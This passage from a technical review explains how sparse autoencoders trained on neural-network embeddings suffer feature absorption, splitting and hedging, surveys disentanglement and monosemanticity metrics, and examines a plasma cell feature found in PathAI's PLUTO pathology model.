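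If the plasma cell feature points along the combined direction, it can reconstruct the patch by itself, with a penalty of 1.41. The immune cell feature then has to be inactive on plasma cells, or the reconstruction would count the shared part twice. It stays active on other immune cells, where the penalty is still 1. The change has no drawback elsewhere because the plasma cell direction never occurs without the immune cell direction. The penalty therefore favours the combined direction however rare plasma cells are.

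Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the loss. In their proof, δ measures how much of the general direction the specific feature has taken over. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the sparsity penalty for an input with both concepts is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. The penalty gets as low as 1 because the proof lets the decoder column grow longer. With columns fixed at length 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

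They then trained small SAEs on artificial data with four concepts, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. When the four concepts were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare concepts could occur only together with the common one, the feature for the common concept switched off on exactly the inputs that contained both. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

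In a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues looked for features that track the first letter of a word. One SAE had a feature for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines selectivity and coverage, and its maximum is 1). The feature was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The second feature's decoder column had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's column, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar total amount of that direction.

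Two interventions supported the reading that information about the first letter had moved into the "short" feature. Setting the feature to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested. It was more frequent in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. They think their rates are underestimates, because their measure counts a case only when the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it misses partial absorption. When they varied the strength of the general concept in artificial data, its feature's activation fell to 0.22 when the specific concept was also present, and to zero when the general concept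 was somewhat weaker. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred with the general one only 95 per cent of the time.

The strength of the sparsity constraint also affected selectivity and coverage. SAEs with few active features per input tended to have selective first-letter features with gaps in coverage, while those with many active features tended to have broader coverage but less selective features. No SAE matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the model's internal activations.

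For cell types, absorption damages the general category more than the specific one. An "immune cell" feature could be perfectly selective and still miss all plasma cells, and a pathologist who looked only at its most active patches would not notice the gap. The plasma cell feature can keep its selectivity and coverage, although it may miss some plasma cells if the dictionary also has features for particular kinds of plasma cell. A clean plasma cell feature is therefore no evidence that the features for broader categories are equally clean.

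### Splitting

A larger dictionary can divide one type into subtypes. Suppose plasma cells come in two forms whose directions have a dot product of 0.8. One feature halfway between them reconstructs either form with a squared error of 0.1. Two features, one for each form, remove the error with a sparsity penalty of 1 per cell. The SAE could also remove it by keeping the general feature and adding the difference between the forms as a correction, but the penalty would then be 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27. Once the dictionary has enough entries, the loss favours two specific features over a general one with corrections.

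Bricken and colleagues described such splitting in their early work on language models. Chanin and colleagues found one first-letter feature for words starting with a lower-case l and another for words starting with a capital L. To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature, then added a second feature and checked whether the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. Splits were more frequent in sparser SAEs.

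When a feature splits, each new feature covers only part of the original cell type, so none matches it one-to-one. The parts are still easy to recognise, and together they can cover the whole type. Absorption is harder to detect because the general feature remains in the dictionary and still looks complete.

### Hedging

A dictionary can also be too small. Suppose it has a feature for immune cells but none for plasma cells, and that 25 of every 100 patches with immune cells contain plasma cells. If the feature's decoder column contains only the immune cell direction, the SAE misses the plasma cell part in those 25 patches, for a squared error of 1 in each and 25 in total. If the column also contains a quarter of the plasma cell direction, the error is 0.5625 in each of the 25 patches and 0.0625 in each of the other 75. The total falls to 18.75 because the mixed column removes more squared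 error from the 25 patches than it adds to the other 75.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. They trained SAEs with a single feature on two artificial concepts, the first present in 25 per cent of inputs. The constant in the decoder supplies some of the second concept for every input. The feature then has to correct this when the first concept is present, by roughly the difference between the two probabilities in each row of the table.

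| Relation between the concepts | Chance of the second when the first is present | Chance of the second when the first is absent | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| Second occurs only with the first | 20% | 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was high |
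| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

Raising the L1 penalty helped only when the correlation was positive, where the blended feature would also be active on some inputs without the first concept. SAEs with two features recovered both concepts whether the correlation was positive or negative, which confirms that the shortage of features caused the blending.

In single-cell data, each cell has only one type, so cell types are always negatively correlated, and a dictionary with too few entries could give a B cell feature a negative T cell component. In tissue, positive correlations between neighbouring types would produce features that blend them, which a reader might mistake for a real mixed category.

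To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that a new feature now represented, the old feature's decoder column should lose that part. They measured how far the old columns moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some.

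These widths do not transfer directly to tissue, because the dictionary's size matters only relative to the number of concepts in the embedding, which nobody knows.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging, where one feature blends several concepts, but makes absorption and splitting more likely. Changing the width alone therefore cannot remove all three problems.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a set of nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest contains only the first few entries, and each larger one adds more, up to the full dictionary. Each must reconstruct the input on its own. The training loss is the sum of the losses at all sizes, so the early entries tend to learn broad, frequent concepts and the later ones more specific details.

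This works against absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the immune cell feature. On a plasma cell patch, its squared error is 1 if that feature is active and 2 if it is inactive, because the dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Absorption would reduce the sparsity term by 0.59λ, or about 0.002 at the λ of 0.004 that Le and colleagues used, which is far less than the added error of 1.

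However, the smallest dictionary is also a very narrow SAE, and hedging occurs in narrow SAEs. Chanin and colleagues conclude that the nested design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so their remedy is to weight the inner dictionary's loss so that the two effects can cancel.

In an artificial test with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the specific concepts differed in frequency (appearing in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the inputs with the general concept), no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, 0.17, the general feature still hedged slightly towards the most frequent concept and showed slight absorption by the rarest. Real cell subtypes also differ in frequency, so they would pose the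 same problem.

Chanin and colleagues trained nested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five sizes from 128 to 32,768 features. They gave each inner dictionary a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one and trained ten SAEs for each fraction. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than both ordinary SAEs and the standard nested design on three measures: how well a single feature identified a concept, how often features split, and how well researchers could remove one class without affecting the others. It also kept absorption low. Higher fractions did better on a fourth measure, the removal of misleading correlations, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

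*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nested SAEs usually score at or near the top on tests of concept detection and removal, and that their results hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. It also notes that nested SAEs are not guaranteed to learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) develops an alternative based on matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not.

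More data does not appear to solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues trained four SAE designs, including a nested one, on three language models, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. Absorption did not fall consistently with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than those trained on the full 500 million. The loss calculation predicts this, because absorption lowers the loss and more examples do not change which code has the lowest loss.

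### Cell types as a hierarchy with continuous stretches

Cell types form a hierarchy, which is the structure that causes these failures. Plasma cells develop from B cells, which are lymphocytes, which are immune cells, so a single plasma cell belongs to several categories. The five-type and 52-type lists divide this hierarchy at different levels, but the SAE's loss depends only on which directions occur in the embedding, how often they occur together and how many dictionary entries are available.

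A small dictionary might have one feature for all lymphocytes. A larger one might have separate features for B cells and T cells, and a still larger one might divide the B cells. Schuster's SAE, whose dictionary is 500 times the length of the embedding, has separate features for three kinds of B cell. In simulations, Schuster found that SAEs of the simplest design recovered the known variables best when the dictionary was 5 to 50 times the embedding's length, with one to five features per variable. Schuster chose a larger dictionary for the real data because redundant features seemed preferable to missed ones.

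Some parts of the hierarchy have no sharp divisions. A red blood cell develops gradually from a stem cell, and the named stages are points along that path. Suppose that an early and a late stage have directions at right angles and that cells move from one to the other along an arc. A cell halfway along has a sparsity penalty of 1.41 if the SAE has features only for the two ends, and 1 if it also has one for the halfway point. With that third feature, the penalty is highest for cells halfway between neighbouring features, at 1.08. Adding features at those midpoints lowers the maximum to 1.02. Each further round lowers it by less, but always by some amount, so the arc has no natural number of stages.

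If the path is closer to a straight line, a single feature can follow it by becoming gradually stronger. Schuster found a feature that was most active along the path of red blood cell development, though it was also moderately active in natural killer cells and some T cells. Most of the features that favour a single cell type favoured developing red blood cells or monocytes, and this was not because they were the most numerous cells. The number of features for a cell type may therefore depend more on how much its cells vary than on how many there are.

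The level at which a feature matches a cell type thus depends partly on dictionary size. A feature that matches "B cell" one-to-one in one SAE may split into three features in a larger SAE trained on the same embeddings.

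## What disentanglement means and how it is measured

Splitting, absorption and hedging each spoil the match between features and cell types in a different way, so a single score may not show what went wrong. Most scores start from a table with a row for each unit and a column for each cell type, where each entry gives the strength of the association between the two. The scores differ in how they measure association and how they summarise the table.

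Disentanglement is the degree to which separate units carry separate factors. A factor is any property that varies across the data, such as the amount of plasma cells in a patch. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) uses the word both as a general term and as the name of one particular score. The names "row score" and "column score" avoid this ambiguity.

### Row scores and column scores

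Eastwood and Williams introduced both scores in 2018, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extended them. For cell types, the first step is to train a probe to predict the amount of each type from all the units. The table entry Rᵢⱼ is unit i's share in the prediction of type j. With a linear probe, this can be the absolute weight on unit i divided by the sum of the absolute weights on all units. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to 1.

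The row score measures whether unit i serves only one of the K cell types. It divides each entry in the row by the row's total, which gives the shares Pᵢ₁ to Pᵢₖ, and subtracts their entropy from 1:

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −(Pᵢ₁ log Pᵢ₁ + … + Pᵢₖ log Pᵢₖ)

Entropy is 0 when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and it is highest when all shares are equal. With logarithms to base K, its maximum is 1. A unit that serves one type therefore scores 1, and a unit that serves all types equally scores 0.

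The column score measures whether a single unit serves type j. It applies the same formula to column j, with logarithms to base L, the number of units:

Cⱼ = 1 − H(R₁ⱼ, …, R_Lⱼ)

The overall column score is an unweighted average over cell types. The overall row score is an average weighted by each row's total, so a feature that tracks tissue folds and doesn't help predict cell types has no effect on it.

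In this invented example, two features serve plasma cells:

| | Plasma cells | Lymphocytes | Fibroblasts | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column score | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |

The overall row score is a perfect 1, but the overall column score is 0.83. Feature splitting gives this pattern. In the opposite case, one feature serves two types:

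| | Plasma cells | Lymphocytes | Fibroblasts | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Column score | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Now the column score is perfect and the overall row score is 0.58. Absorption can lower both scores if the list includes a general category such as immune cells. The plasma cell feature then helps predict two categories, and the weight in the immune cell column is split between two features.

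If both scores are 1 and there are as many units as cell types, the match is one-to-one, but the scores don't measure how strong it is, because every column adds up to 1 however poor the prediction. A feature that detects only a fifth of the plasma cells gets a perfect column score if no other feature helps detect them. Eastwood and Williams therefore added a third score, informativeness, which rises as the probe's error falls.

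Informativeness can be perfect when the other two scores are zero. For example, a linear probe can recover plasma cells (a) and fibroblasts (b) exactly from the rotated code (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. But the probe gives both units equal weight for both types, so every row and column score is 0. Eastwood and colleagues use a similar linear mixture to motivate a further score, explicitness, which is high when a simple probe does as well as a complex one.

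Longer codes score higher on some of these measures. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of 5 to 500 entries on images with seven known factors. As the codes got longer, informativeness rose from 0.75 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93. The column score also depends on code length, which is the base of its logarithm. If two units share a cell type equally, the score is 0.88 in a code with 384 entries, the size of PLUTO's embedding, and 0.91 in one with 3,072, the size of Le and colleagues' SAE.

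### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no trained probe. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing a unit's value reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, they take the two most informative units and subtract the lower value from the higher:

gap for type j = (I(best unit; type j) − I(second-best unit; type j)) / H(type j)

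Dividing the gap by the factor's entropy, H(type j), scales it to between 0 and 1. The mutual information gap is the average of these scaled gaps over all factors.

Suppose that plasma cells and fibroblasts each appear in half of all patches, independently and always in amount 1. With pure units, one unit gives the full bit of information about plasma cells and the other gives none, so the gap is 1. In the rotated code, the unit based on a + b is 0 or 2 (before scaling) in half of the patches, which shows whether plasma cells are present. In the other half it is 1, and plasma cells are equally likely to be present or absent. This unit therefore carries half a bit about plasma cells. The unit based on a − b also carries half a bit, so the gap is 0.

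The gap is also 0 if two units are perfect copies of each other. Chen and colleagues intended this, because they consider the second copy unnecessary. This is harsh for an SAE, since two equally good B cell features would score the same as having none.

However, the mutual information gap can miss mixing within a single unit. If one unit equals a + 2b and the others are silent, each of its four possible values corresponds to a different combination of the two types. The gap is then 1 for both types, although the unit responds to both. In this respect, the gap is closer to the column score than to the row score.

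How often such differences matter depends on the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six scores on seven sets of artificial or controlled images. Except for modularity, which measures whether each unit depends on at most one factor, the scores ranked the trained models similarly on three of the sets, but agreement was only mild on the others. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), traced the disagreements both to different definitions and to different ways of estimating the associations. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) still called finding a reliable measure a major challenge and proposed a new one.

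### Why data alone cannot fix the factors

All these scores need labels for the true factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that training without labels is not guaranteed to find those factors unless the method makes assumptions about them. Their theorem covers two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible functions can remix such factors so that every new variable depends on every old one, without changing the joint distribution.

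The simplest case is two independent factors that follow the same bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. For factors with other distributions, one can reshape each into a bell curve, rotate the pair and undo the reshaping.

The same images could therefore have come from either the original factors or the remixed ones. A code that separates one set must mix the other, and unlabelled images contain no evidence about which set is true.

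Sparsity, the assumption that most factors are absent from most inputs, can distinguish pure units from rotated ones. Suppose plasma cells and fibroblasts each appear in 10 per cent of patches, independently. A pure unit is nonzero in 10 per cent of patches, but a rotated unit is nonzero whenever either type is present, which is about 19 per cent. The rotation therefore changes the distribution of values, and a method that selects for many zeros can detect it. Locatello and colleagues mention a related result from independent component analysis, in which a method can recover independent factors from linear mixtures if the factors do not follow bell curves.

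Sparsity without linearity is not enough to disentangle the two cell types. A nonlinear function could remix the amounts of the two cell types only in patches that contain both, leaving all other patches unchanged, and every unit would keep the same number of zeros. An SAE limits such remixing because its decoder can only add up fixed directions. Training the SAE does not show whether cell types fit these two assumptions better than some other set of factors, which depends on the tissue and the network.

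Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods designed to disentangle factors without labels, with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the training settings affected the scores more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress images into ten numbers, so the figures do not transfer to SAEs, but checking SAEs for disentanglement also requires labels.

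### How the choice of association changes the verdict

Even with perfect labels, researchers must choose which measure to report. Suppose a cell type makes up 2 per cent of cells, and a feature is active on 90 per cent of the cells of that type and 3 per cent of all others. Among 10,000 cells, the feature is active on 180 of the 200 cells of that type and on 294 of the other 9,800.

| Measure | Question | Result |
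|---|---|---|
| Coverage, or recall | On what share of the type is the feature active? | 90% |
| Ratio of activation rates | How much likelier is activation on the type than on another cell? | 30 times |
| Precision | What share of the active cells belong to the type? | 38% |
| Fold enrichment | How much more common is the type among active cells than overall? | 19 times |
| F1 | How good are precision and coverage together? | 0.53 |
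| Correlation | How closely do activation and type vary together? | 0.57 |
| AUROC | How often does a cell of the type rank above another cell, counting ties as half? | 0.935 |
| AUPRC | What is the average precision as the threshold falls? | 0.34 |

The feature scores very well on the ratio of activation rates and poorly on precision, and both figures are correct. Precision is low because other cells outnumber the type by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. To reach 90 per cent precision, the feature would have to be active on no more than 0.2 per cent of other cells, making it about 440 times as likely to be active on a cell of the type as on another cell.

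This weakness lowers AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, much more than it lowers AUROC. AUPRC also has to be judged relative to how common the cell type is. Here, the AUPRC of 0.34 is still far above the 0.02 that a random feature would get.

Precision also depends on the mix of cells. If the type made up half of the cells, the same activation rates would give a precision of 97 per cent. The same feature could therefore seem selective for plasma cells in inflamed tissue, where they are common, and unselective in healthy tissue. Activation rates are easier to compare across tissues, but precision is the relevant measure for the claim that an active feature means the cell type is present.

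An enrichment test gives the probability that an association at least this strong would arise by chance. With enough cells, even very weak associations pass the test. For example, if 2,000 of 100,000 cells belong to a type, a feature that is active on 12 per cent of that type and 10 per cent of the other cells has a p-value of about 0.003, but only 2.4 per cent of the cells it is active on belong to the type. A small p-value is therefore evidence of some association, but not evidence that the feature is selective for the type.

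The row score also depends on which measure of association the table uses. Suppose that the other 98 per cent of cells in the main example are divided equally among four types, and that the feature is active in 3 per cent of each. If the table contains activation rates, the row is 0.9 for the first type and 0.03 for each of the other four, and the row score is 0.67. If it contains numbers of active cells, the row is 180 for the first type and 73.5 for each of the others, and the score is 0.05. The same feature therefore scores as fairly pure or almost completely mixed, depending on whether the table corrects for how common each type is.

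Correlation has another weakness in tissue, where neighbouring cell types rise and fall together. The benchmark by Vilars and colleagues therefore combines correlation with an impurity term.

### Comparing images instead of labels

Some newer scores compare SAE features directly with the units of the original network. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, devised one that needs no labels. Their Monosemanticity Score is high if a second, independently trained image network produces similar representations of the images that activate a unit.

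The calculation has three steps. The second network turns each image into an embedding, and the cosine similarity s between two embeddings measures how alike the images are. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each pair of images then gets a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations, and the score is the weighted average similarity:

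MS = sum of (aₙ aₘ sₙₘ) / sum of (aₙ aₘ), over all pairs of different images n and m

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. With that divisor, a feature active on few images could not reach the reported scores near 1, so the researchers must have computed the weighted average.

In a study to check the score against human judgement, 71 participants compared pairs of image sets and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one unit. The study had 1,000 questions, with three answers to each. The majority agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 93 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

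Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, using ImageNet photographs. The best original unit in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01, while the best feature in a nested SAE of the same width scored 0.82. About 90 per cent of that SAE's features scored higher than the original units. Because the widths were equal, the improvement must have come from the sparse code and not from extra entries.

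On average, the original units scored 0.0135 and the features of nested SAEs scored between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on width, so most features were far from the near-perfect examples. Sparser codes scored higher but explained less of the variation in the embeddings. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31 per cent of the variation. With 50 active features, the average fell to 0.07 and the SAE explained 75 per cent.

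The score also puts dense units at a disadvantage. After rescaling, a dense unit's values are well above 0 for most images. Nearly all pairs of images therefore have substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. This explains why the original units all scored about the same. Even if a dense unit's 50 highest values all came from parrots, the other images would outweigh them. SAE features avoid this problem because they are exactly 0 for most images. Sparsity alone does not raise the score, since a feature active on a few random images would also score about 0.01 on average. But a fairer comparison would first set all but the highest values of each dense unit to zero.

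The scores depend heavily on the second network. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, a general image network. When they used a smaller version of CLIP instead, the original units averaged 0.48 and the nested SAE features 0.54 to 0.62. The SAE features still scored higher, but by a factor of at most 1.3 instead of about 17. On tissue, the score would depend on whether the second network can tell plasma cells from lymphocytes, and a network trained on photographs might represent all H&E patches similarly.

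The score also does not measure coverage, so a feature that is active on only two nearly identical images scores close to 1. Scores tend to be higher for narrow categories, too. In a nested SAE trained on photographs of animals and plants, the average score rose from 0.06 for the three features in the smallest dictionary to 0.24 for the features added last, which tended to correspond to narrower biological groups. A perfect feature for all immune cells could therefore score lower than one for a subtype of plasma cell.

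The researchers tested for duplicate features by comparing the 16 images that most activated each of 12,278 features. Only about 0.02 per cent of all pairs of features shared any image. This is good evidence against exact copies but not against splitting, because two features that divide one category between them would also have different top images.

### Separating activation distributions

Fereidouni and colleagues' concept separability score uses labels to compare the whole distribution of a unit's values for each category, not just whether the unit is active. A unit could be active for both business news and sports news, but its values could still distinguish them if they were near 2 for one and near 8 for the other.

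For k categories, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average of the k distributions minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 when all the distributions are the same and log₂ k when no two overlap. The score is the square root of this divergence, divided by the square root of log₂ k so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over all units in the layer.

They applied it to the language model Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs, using five labelled text datasets:

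| Dataset | Original units | SAE, about 16,000 features | SAE, about 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results, with the score for emotions rising from 0.291 to 0.643. At a fixed width, sparser SAEs scored higher. On news topics, a 16,000-feature SAE scored 0.650 with about 116 active features and 0.567 with about 285.

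A unit can score high without being monosemantic. Suppose there are four cell types, and a unit has one set of values for plasma cells and lymphocytes and a completely separate set for fibroblasts and macrophages. Its divergence is 1 bit, so its score is 1/√2, or 0.71. A second unit that separates plasma cells perfectly from the other three types, which it treats alike, has a divergence of 0.81 bits and a score of only 0.64. The first unit scores higher, even though it doesn't single out one type, because it divides the four types more evenly.

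Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by giving a unit a score of 1 if all of its activations come from one category. This rule helps SAE features but almost never helps dense units, which are active on every input. It also gives a perfect score to any feature that is active on only one text in the dataset, whatever that feature responds to. Some of the larger SAE's advantage may come from such features, since a wider dictionary tends to have more rarely active features.

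The separability score helps predict how selectively a category can be removed from a model's predictions. The researchers partly suppressed the units relevant to one category, trying to remove it while leaving the others intact. Across both models, the selectivity of the removal correlated with the score at 0.77. With the method they developed, removal was more selective in the SAE than among the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons on Gemma.

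### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. Three of the tests are directly relevant to whether separate features represent separate categories.

Sparse probing is the measure most like searching for a plasma cell feature. For each category, the researchers choose the feature whose average activation differs most between texts inside and outside the category. They then train a classifier on that feature alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. The 35 tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. The best single units of the original model averaged 0.65 accuracy, and all the SAEs did significantly better.

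At least 20 per cent of the examples in every task belong to the category, so the test provides little evidence about rare types. The feature from the earlier example, active on 90 per cent of its type and 3 per cent of other cells, would have a precision of 88 per cent rather than 38 per cent if its type made up 20 per cent of cells. The test also distinguished poorly between SAE designs, whose scores all fell within a narrow range.

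The original units are a weak baseline because their axes may be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which rotates the axes to the directions of greatest variation but does not make the code sparse. The SAEs' lead over the principal components grew substantially when the classifier could use five features instead of one. Part of a single SAE feature's advantage over a single dense unit may therefore come from better axes rather than sparsity.

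Targeted probe perturbation tests whether categories use separate groups of features. Starting with one classifier per category, researchers set the features most relevant to one category to zero, usually 20 of them, and measure how much each classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the chosen category minus the average fall for the others. If removing the plasma cell features lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for plasma cells and by an average of 4 for other types, the score would be 0.26. A low score can mean that the removed features also help identify other types, or that the remaining features still carry information about plasma cells.

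In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a dataset of only male professors and female nurses, so that it relies on both gender and profession. They then set the gender features to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. A tissue version could use a plasma cell classifier trained only on patches where plasma cells and lymphocytes occur together.

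These tests mainly compare SAEs with each other, and they show that a wider and sparser dictionary does not always separate categories better. As width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction improved and individual features became easier for a language model to describe. But most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations, and absorption increased. Only nested SAEs generally improved at separating categories as they grew. On targeted probe perturbation, the best scores came from SAEs with more than 400 active features per input, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature, as in the merged features that the L1 penalty can favour.

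Scores based on differences, such as targeted probe perturbation, can mislead when the underlying classifiers differ in accuracy. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on this measure than SAEs trained on the finished model. The classifiers for the random model were much less accurate to begin with, so Karvonen and colleagues advise against comparing the two scores. The same caution applies to comparing tissue networks whose cell-type probes differ in accuracy.

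### The list of types, their correlations and the choice of average

The disentanglement scores come from research on generated images, where researchers know every factor because they set it themselves. One of Chen and colleagues' datasets contains simple shapes in every combination of 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to such toy datasets. In tissue, cell types are only some of the factors that vary, and they are neither equally common nor independent.

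Like the term "monosemantic", these scores depend on the list of categories. A unit that responds equally to two types has a row score of 0.57 on a list of five types and 0.82 on a list of 52, because two types are a smaller share of the longer list. Scores from the two lists are therefore not comparable. A list also leaves most of the dictionary unexamined, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests cover only a fraction of each SAE's features. The Monosemanticity Score has no explicit list, but it depends instead on how the second network measures similarity.

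Correlation between cell types can make a pure feature look mixed. Suppose plasma cells appear in 10 per cent of patches, and lymphocytes appear in 80 per cent of those patches and 30 per cent of the others. A perfect plasma cell feature is active on 23 per cent of patches with lymphocytes and 3 per cent of patches without them. Its activation rate is about seven times as high when lymphocytes are present, although it does not respond to them. Comparing patches that have the same amount of lymphocytes removes this effect, provided that plasma cells sometimes occur without lymphocytes. If they never do, no score can separate a plasma cell feature from one that is active only when both types are present.

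A study's conclusion can reverse depending on whether it reports the best unit or the average. In the last layer of CLIP, widening the nested SAE from 4 to 64 times the layer's width raised the best Monosemanticity Score from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13, because a larger share of the features were poor. The best score is enough to show that a clean feature exists. The average describes a feature picked at random, so it also counts features that nobody expects to match a cell type.

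Neither number is a test of the one-to-one claim, which covers every cell type on the list. To test it, a study needs to find the best feature for each type on one set of samples and measure that feature's precision and coverage on another. It should report the results for each type separately, because good results for cancer cells could raise the average enough to hide a complete failure on mast cells.

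## The plasma cell feature found in a tissue-image model

The main evidence that a sparse autoencoder can give one cell type its own feature in tissue images is SAE-1736, a feature that tracks plasma cells. Le and colleagues at the pathology company PathAI found it in 2024 in the embeddings of the company's own model, PLUTO. This line of work started with their study. Since then, *PLUTO-4* (Padigela, Nofallah and colleagues, 2025) has described PathAI's next generation of models, which used 551,164 slides, about 3.5 times as many as PLUTO. Other groups have examined other models. In *Histoscope* (2026), for example, pathologists judged the features.

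The strength of the claim changed from version to version. The first, *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings across modalities* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024), presents the work as a preliminary investigation. The abstract of a workshop version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports an interpretable sparse representation of biological concepts, but Le and colleagues don't call their own features monosemantic there. The December 2024 revision does call them monosemantic. The 2025 workshop version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, keeps the word and adds that complete monosemanticity needs more work.

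### How the study worked

PLUTO is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and combines information from the squares over a series of layers. Juyal, Padigela and colleagues (2024) trained it on 195 million images from 158,852 slides. It has 22 million parameters, which is small for a pathology model, since three of the five others in their comparison have 307 million or more.

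PLUTO was trained without labels to produce similar embeddings for different crops of the same image and to fill in hidden parts of images. Juyal and colleagues added samples from cells and regions that pathologists had marked by hand, drawing on more than four million annotations, but discarded the labels. PLUTO therefore never received the label "plasma cell", although the pathologists' choice of what to mark affected which images it trained on.

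Le and colleagues trained an SAE with 3,072 features on PLUTO's embeddings of 1.1 million patches. The patches came from slides of breast, lung and prostate cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. PLUTO's training data also include TCGA, so patches that were new to the SAE may have been used to train PLUTO.

PathExplore, another PathAI product, counted the five cell types in each patch. Le and colleagues then looked for the SAE feature and the dense unit whose values correlated best with each count.

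### What the dense units followed

Le and colleagues inspected the dense units by eye and give units 27, 118 and 239 as examples. This inspection described units by visual properties, while the later comparison with cell counts used cell types. Unit 27 mixes three visual properties, since it rises with large, round cells on a purple background. It could still track mostly one cell type if that type tended to have all three properties. The inspection therefore shows that single units are hard to describe in words, but the cell counts are needed to show whether they mix cell types.

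### SAE-1736 and unit 148

| | SAE-1736 | Unit 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with plasma cell count | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Square of that correlation | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Other four cell types | All below 0.1 | Also follows lymphocytes and macrophages |
| Entropy score (lower is purer) | 0.42 | 0.65 |

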